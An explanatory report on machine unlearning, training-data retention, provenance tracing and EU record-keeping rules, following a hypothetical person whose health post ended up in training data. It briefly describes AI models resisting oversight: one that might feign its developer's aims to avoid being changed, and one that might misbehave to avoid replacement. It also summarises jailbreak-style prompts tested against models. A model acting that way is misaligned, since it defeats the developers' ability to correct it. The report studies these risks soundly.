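| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
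| With 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model on both tests, with almost the same loss. The steering that produced its lowest toxicity scores harmed its ordinary writing much more. Adding more than 10% 4chan data weakened the benefit.

The advantage also depended on the method. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the ToxiGen score was 27.5 for the model with 4chan data and 38.9 for the clean one. After ordinary training on good examples, the scores were 37.6 and 39.3. Li and colleagues also tried 200 prompts designed to get past the models' defences. With strong steering, 77 succeeded against the model with 4chan data and 92 against the clean one, a difference that could be due to chance.

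These results are a reasonable argument for keeping some toxic text in training, but they don't show that a model needs to know who the abuse was about. A developer could replace names and other identifying details before training. Li and colleagues did not test whether the benefit would remain if these details were replaced, but a model can probably learn to recognise an insult without the victim's name.

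Toxic text and personal data can occur together. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents in one large collection, the Pile, were 1.4 to 1.9 times more likely than average to contain various kinds of personal details, but they found no such link in the other collection they studied. A developer that keeps toxic text for safety may therefore also keep a good deal of personal data, unless it removes the personal details first.

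Removing data can also leave some groups poorly represented. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) reports that filters for toxic text have marginalised minority dialects and mentions of minority identities. Deletion requests could have a similar effect if many came from one small group, such as people who write about epilepsy. A developer could then look for other material on epilepsy, with its writers' permission, which would be a better solution than refusing one person's request.

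### Knowledge that is both useful and dangerous

Software security is a harder case because the same knowledge serves attackers and defenders. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that a model made to forget security flaws may no longer identify similar flaws or avoid them in new settings. A hospital's security team may need details that a stranger shouldn't get, and deleting those details from the model takes them away from both. Controlling who can use which version of a model would suit this case better than deletion.

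Dangerous skills can also arise from harmless facts. Barez and colleagues point out that a model might rebuild a way to attack a computer system by combining basic programming concepts. Removing only the obviously dangerous material may therefore fail, while removing everything that could contribute would badly damage the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives the example of deleting all high school chemistry so that a model can't work out something dangerous, which would probably go too far.

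Barez and colleagues mostly argue from examples here and don't measure how often such blind spots occur. *Deep Ignorance* gives some reason for optimism, since filtering out texts related to dangerous pathogens left the models' other abilities about the same.

The problem hardly arises for Ilse, because detecting a cyberattack doesn't require knowing about her seizure. Barez and colleagues themselves consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, since it concerns specific, identifiable records. They call removing the effect of particular training data "relatively straightforward". That looks too optimistic given the recovery tests described earlier, although one person's post is a much narrower target for removal than a skill.

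Some safeguards need personal data. A filter may have to recognise a woman's name and address to stop a chatbot from helping her former partner find her. The operator can keep those details in the filter and out of the main model's weights, but then has to protect them.

Forgetting can also help with safety. Barez and colleagues suggest that unlearning could remove a model's knowledge of its own situation, because a model with that knowledge might pretend to share its developer's aims to avoid being changed. Safety is therefore a reason to choose carefully what a model learns, and sometimes to remove it.

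### Tracing an answer to its source

An investigator who wants to know why a chatbot said that Ilse had caused a crash needs to search its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that traces a model's output back to its training data, which contains trillions of tokens.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes software that matches a model's answers to its training data. The software splits an answer into tokens. From the start of each word, it finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data, then discards any run that lies inside a longer one. In an answer about the singer Celine Dion, it found several matching phrases, including one about her first performances "at a young age".

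The search is fast because it uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. Because the list is sorted, the software can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range it searches. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, this takes about 40 comparisons.

Exact matching works less well when the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. The tool had an advantage on excerpts of seven tokens, but on excerpts of more than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. OLMoTrace would probably find a word-for-word copy of Ilse's post but miss the source of "She had a fit at the office."

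A match also doesn't prove that a document caused the answer, because thousands of others may contain the same phrase. Fact-tracing research tries to identify the training examples that lead a model to state a fact. *TRAK* (2023) describes one test of such methods, in which researchers train a model further on a set of abstracts, pick out the questions it answers correctly only afterwards, and check whether the method finds the abstracts containing those facts. This also requires access to the training data.

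Deleting data can mislead this kind of investigation. Suppose the developer removes the forum thread from its corpus but keeps using the old model. When the model repeats the crash story, a search of the corpus finds nothing, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the model made it up. A sealed copy of the original corpus would prevent this mistake. It could also help with later deletions, because some methods need the remaining data to estimate what a model trained without a given record would look like.

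A much smaller record may sometimes be enough. The developer could delete the thread but keep a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text. Anyone who still had a copy could confirm that the corpus had contained it. The fingerprint would reveal little about a 150-token post, but it would be unsafe for a phone number, because an attacker could calculate the fingerprints of all possible numbers and look for a match. The fingerprint also matches only exact copies, so it couldn't replace a full search.

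A sealed corpus protects Ilse only if access to it is very limited. If the developer opened the search tool to everyone, a neighbour could type in her name and find her post. Even with limited access, the developer still needs a legal reason to keep the post after she objects.

### Traits hidden in data that looks harmless

Even a complete copy of the training data isn't always enough to explain a model's behaviour. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. The experimenters tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers, then train a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes picks up the obsession and gives replies like "Purrfect!", although nothing in its training data refers to cats.

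Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, in the GPT-4.1 family and in a smaller open model, but it may not be a general feature of training. The title of the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a method of further training that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. Outsiders can't easily check this explanation for the commercial models because OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning procedure.

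If a dangerous trait spread in this way, an investigator who read the training data would see only numbers. To find the cause, they would need to know which model generated the data and, ideally, be able to test that model. Developers therefore have a good reason to record where generated data comes from, but only a weak reason to keep personal data, since the numbers contain none.

The effect could also complicate deletion. Suppose a developer retrains a model without Ilse's post and later trains it on text written by the old model. Even if the developer removes every mention of Ilse from that text, the old model could still influence the new one. The cat experiment involved a general preference and doesn't show that a fact about a private person can pass through unrelated numbers. But a developer who promises that a model is free of deleted data should record whether its training data included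 an older model's output.

### Sensitive data for bias tests

To test whether a system discriminates against people with epilepsy, an auditor has to know which people in the test have it. Suppose a company's recruitment software rejects 30% of applicants with epilepsy and 20% of the others. If the test includes 100 people with epilepsy and several thousand without, the gap is about 2.2 times the standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If 40 of the 100 withdraw their data and the rates stay the same, the gap is only 1.7 times the standard error. That falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the company could say the test found nothing.

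EU law has recently made such tests easier. The AI Act already allowed developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing written before the law passed, reports that the technology industry group CCIA Europe welcomed the extension, while the consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about it. A European doctors' association wanted companies to use such data only where strictly necessary, a standard the amending act adopts.

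The act also carries over the existing conditions, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. A company may use sensitive data only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work. It must limit access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

These rules keep the data for bias tests separate from the data that trains a model, but they could also make outside audits harder. On a strict reading, the company can't give the records to an independent auditor, and a later investigator can't repeat the test once the company has deleted them. Publishing the method would help, but it would not let anyone check the result.

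### What the AI Act makes companies keep

The AI Act imposes several record-keeping duties, but few of them would help someone check a deletion. Developers of high-risk systems must write technical documentation before they sell a system and keep it up to date. The system must also be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The act as adopted in 2024 requires developers to keep the documentation for ten years and any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, set a different period.

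The logs describe how a finished system operates. If the police use facial recognition, for instance, the log must record when they used the system, which database it searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. These records help an investigator work out how a wrongful arrest happened, but they don't show which documents a developer put into each training batch.

The rules on training data come closer to requiring developers to keep it, though they don't expressly require keeping every document. Developers must have procedures that cover where their data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. The data must also be representative enough for the system's purpose. The 2024 text gives market surveillance authorities access to training datasets when they need it, but they can't inspect data that no longer exists.

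A developer can therefore grant Ilse's request and still comply if its documentation remains accurate. She could even benefit if the developer recorded when it deleted the post and which models had already trained on it, without repeating what the post said.

These duties also have limited reach for now. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028, and many ordinary chatbots will not count as high-risk. Developers of general-purpose models have to publish a summary of their training content, but Ilse won't be able to learn from it whether that content included her post.

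### Chats that outlast their deletion

In 2025 a New York court gave an investigation priority over users' deletion requests. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. In May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if users had asked for their deletion or privacy laws might require it. The publishers feared that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would be especially likely to erase their chats.

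OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but a district judge upheld it in June. OpenAI no longer had to preserve new chats after 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the records it had already saved. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose agreements ruled out any retention. If Ilse's cousin had pasted the forum thread into an ordinary ChatGPT account that summer and then deleted the chat, OpenAI would have had to keep a copy.

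Keeping the archive separate from the model seems to have worked here. OpenAI said that it stored the chats in a separate system, that only a small legal and security team could see them, and that it could use them only to meet legal obligations. But a court can open records that a company promised to keep private, so an archive may not stay closed. In November 2025 the same judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, though these dated from 2022 to 2024, before the preservation order.

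Companies also keep some chats for their own safety work. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and may keep the scores its safety classifiers give them for up to seven. Google's terms in 2025 allowed it to keep Gemini chats for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them, even if the user deleted them, though the chats were detached from the user's account. Such records can help a safety team recognise a repeated attack or investigate harm discovered months later.

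One risk is that a log kept for safety can become training data. Anthropic's policy allows it to use flagged chats to train models for its safety team. Suppose its software wrongly flagged the cousin's request for advice about Ilse. Ilse's health information could then influence a monitoring model, even if the cousin had opted out of ordinary training. Only a few employees could use such a model, so the danger of disclosure would be small. But if Ilse objects to any use of her data, her objection would apply to this model too.

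Clear limits on an archive would reduce this risk. Xu and colleagues propose that the rules for a removal request cover how long operators may keep the data, how they may use it later, and when they may restore it. For an audit archive, the developer could set an end date, record every access and prohibit training on the contents. An outside body would have to check that the developer followed these limits, because even a sealed log would be stored on the developer's own computers.

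### Old models

A developer who keeps old weights for investigators also keeps whatever personal information those weights encode. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses extensively internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to protect future research and the interests of users attached to older models. It also cited the models' possible welfare and the risk that a model might misbehave to avoid replacement.

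Preserved weights are useful to auditors. If a retired chatbot gave dangerous advice, an investigator could test the model that gave it. Several of the deletion checks described earlier also compare the models from before and after deletion. If better extraction methods appear in ten years, researchers could use them to find out what today's models had memorised.

Those same methods would make the old models a greater threat to privacy. A thief who obtained both the old and the new weights could compare them and perhaps recover what the developer had removed at Ilse's request. The longer the developer keeps the old model, the more time there is for someone to steal it and for extraction methods to improve.

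If a model's weights contain personal data, the law may not allow a company to keep the model indefinitely. The GDPR generally forbids a company to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than it needs to. It makes an exception for research with suitable safeguards, but the company would have to explain why its research needs that particular model.

A possible compromise is to encrypt the retired weights with two keys and give one to an independent body, which would release it only for an approved investigation. The company could no longer use the model as it liked, and stolen files would be useless without both keys. Ilse's data would remain in the model, though, so she would still depend on the independent body to judge when an investigation justified decrypting it.
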